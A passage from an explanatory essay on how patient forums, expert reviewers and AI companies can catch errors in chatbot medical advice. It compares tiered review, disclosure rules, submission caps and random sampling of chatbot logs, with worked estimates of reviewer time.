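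Members did correct claims that were easy to look up. When a caregiver passed on a chatbot's false claim that public insurance now covered an expensive drug, others quickly said it didn't. Experienced members could also improve a relayed claim. In one thread, an AI recommended a treatment that the patient's doctor had advised against. Members explained that only one of the treatment's two forms was risky for people with weakened immune systems. Doctors elsewhere later acted in line with the AI's and the forum's advice.

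Members could also be wrong about the AI. One frightened patient posted a chatbot's alarming interpretation of a lab report, and a member tried to reassure them by suggesting that the chatbot had misread it. The uploaded report showed no sign of a misreading, and the value was abnormal enough to cause concern. A patient who accepts such reassurance may never take a correct claim to a doctor.

He's percentages are approximate, because a language model coded the threads and only one person checked the coding. The forum was also open to promotion, and one account recommended the same two AI tools in dozens of near-identical posts, which He's analysis excluded. So a forum like this gives patients valuable support and sometimes catches a mistake, but it doesn't reliably filter AI claims.

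### Rules at the expert's door

Experts can also change how they handle the claims they receive. In *tiered review*, someone looks at each claim briefly, and the expert fully checks only the most doubtful or dangerous ones. This saves time, but it finds many errors only if the first reader sorts the claims well. In the earlier case, an expert has 11 hours for 440 claims and would catch 33 errors by spending half the usual time on each. To match that by fully checking only 220 claims, the first reader would have to include about three quarters of the wrong claims in those 220, even before counting the time spent sorting.

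Claims are easier to sort by stakes than by accuracy. A receptionist can't tell whether a chatbot is right that a patient should stop taking a heart drug, but can see that the claim should go to a doctor first. Tiered review, which puts high-stakes claims first, could therefore prevent more harm even if it catches fewer errors. But it can miss a garbled claim that looks harmless, as when a patient mentions a headache without saying that it began suddenly.

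Rules requiring people to disclose AI use are easy to introduce, but if a court or software project treats AI-assisted work more harshly, people have a reason to hide it. Disclosure also becomes less useful once nearly everyone uses AI, as happened at curl. Requiring people to share the AI conversation, or at least the part that supports their claim, would be more useful. This gives the expert more to read and raises the privacy problem again, though less so for a bug report than for a medical question.

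Limits on submissions, such as fees or a cap per sender, protect the expert's time but don't make any claim easier to check. They would raise the average quality of claims only if people dropped their worst claims first. If users are no better at choosing than the Oxford participants, a cap that halves the number of claims would make an expert with enough time miss nearly half of the errors they would otherwise have caught. A cap makes more sense where experts are already overwhelmed and people can't get round it by opening a new account.

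### Checking the model without relying on users

An AI company already holds its users' conversations, so it can have experts check claims without waiting for users to bring them. Brodeur and colleagues mention two medical services that check chatbot replies directly. A doctor must rate every reply from Mo, Alan Health's chatbot, within 15 minutes. Therabot's staff monitor all responses and contact the patient if one is inappropriate.

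General chatbots have too many users for doctors to check every reply. If each of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users asked one question a week and a doctor spent a minute checking each reply, the work would take 5 million hours a week, or about 125,000 doctors working full time.

Checking a random sample takes much less work. If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a sample of 220 answers has only a 20% chance of including one, but a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. At three minutes per answer, checking 3,000 would take 150 hours, or about a month for one doctor. Reviewers could find more of these mistakes by sampling more heavily from conversations about severe symptoms or stopping a medicine, then adjusting for this when they estimate the overall error rate. They could also use the same sample to detect a lean like the Sichuan chatbot's.

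With direct sampling, users don't choose which claims experts see or garble them along the way, and the review doesn't take time from anyone's appointment. Reviewers can also judge the user's question before they read the model's answer, which reduces anchoring. But a company that samples its own logs is checking its own product, so outside experts should draw the sample and publish the results. Removing identifying details also takes work. In the Boston study, staff did this by hand for every transcript before sending it to Google.

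Reviewing a sample of answers measures how often the model fails. It protects the person who received a wrong answer only if reviewers read that answer quickly and can contact them, so doctors still have to protect their own patients. OpenAI and Anthropic need both sampling and doctors' checks if they expect doctors to catch mistakes that reach patients.

Reviewers who read only the logs would also miss whatever the user left out. To find the resulting mistakes, someone has to speak to a sample of users or compare the conversations with later diagnoses, as Brodeur and colleagues did. That requires consent, and the people who give it may not be typical. The 98 patients in their analysis accounted for about 7% of the clinic's urgent visits during the study and tended to be younger than its other patients.
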